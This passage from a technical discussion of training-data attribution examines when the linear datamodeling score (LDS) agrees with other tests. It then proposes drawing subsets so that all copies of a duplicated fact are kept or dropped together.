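On ordinary data, the LDS often agrees with tests that use only the top-ranked examples. Li and colleagues compared it with their own test, which takes one extra training step on those examples. The two agreed closely across attribution methods, except for the one based on similar internal representations. But their Wikipedia text contained no planted copies, and an extra step on a fact the model has already learned may have little effect. The agreement therefore might not hold for redundant facts.

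Heidari and colleagues recommend using the LDS together with other measures, such as the error in predicting joint removals. A tester who can identify the copies can also draw subsets that include or omit each set of copies as a unit. All five copies would then be absent from half of the subsets instead of 3%, and the ceiling for that fact would return to 1. Each retrained model would still train on about half of the data. This test can measure how much the output depends on the fact, but it can't check how a method divides the credit among the documents that state it.
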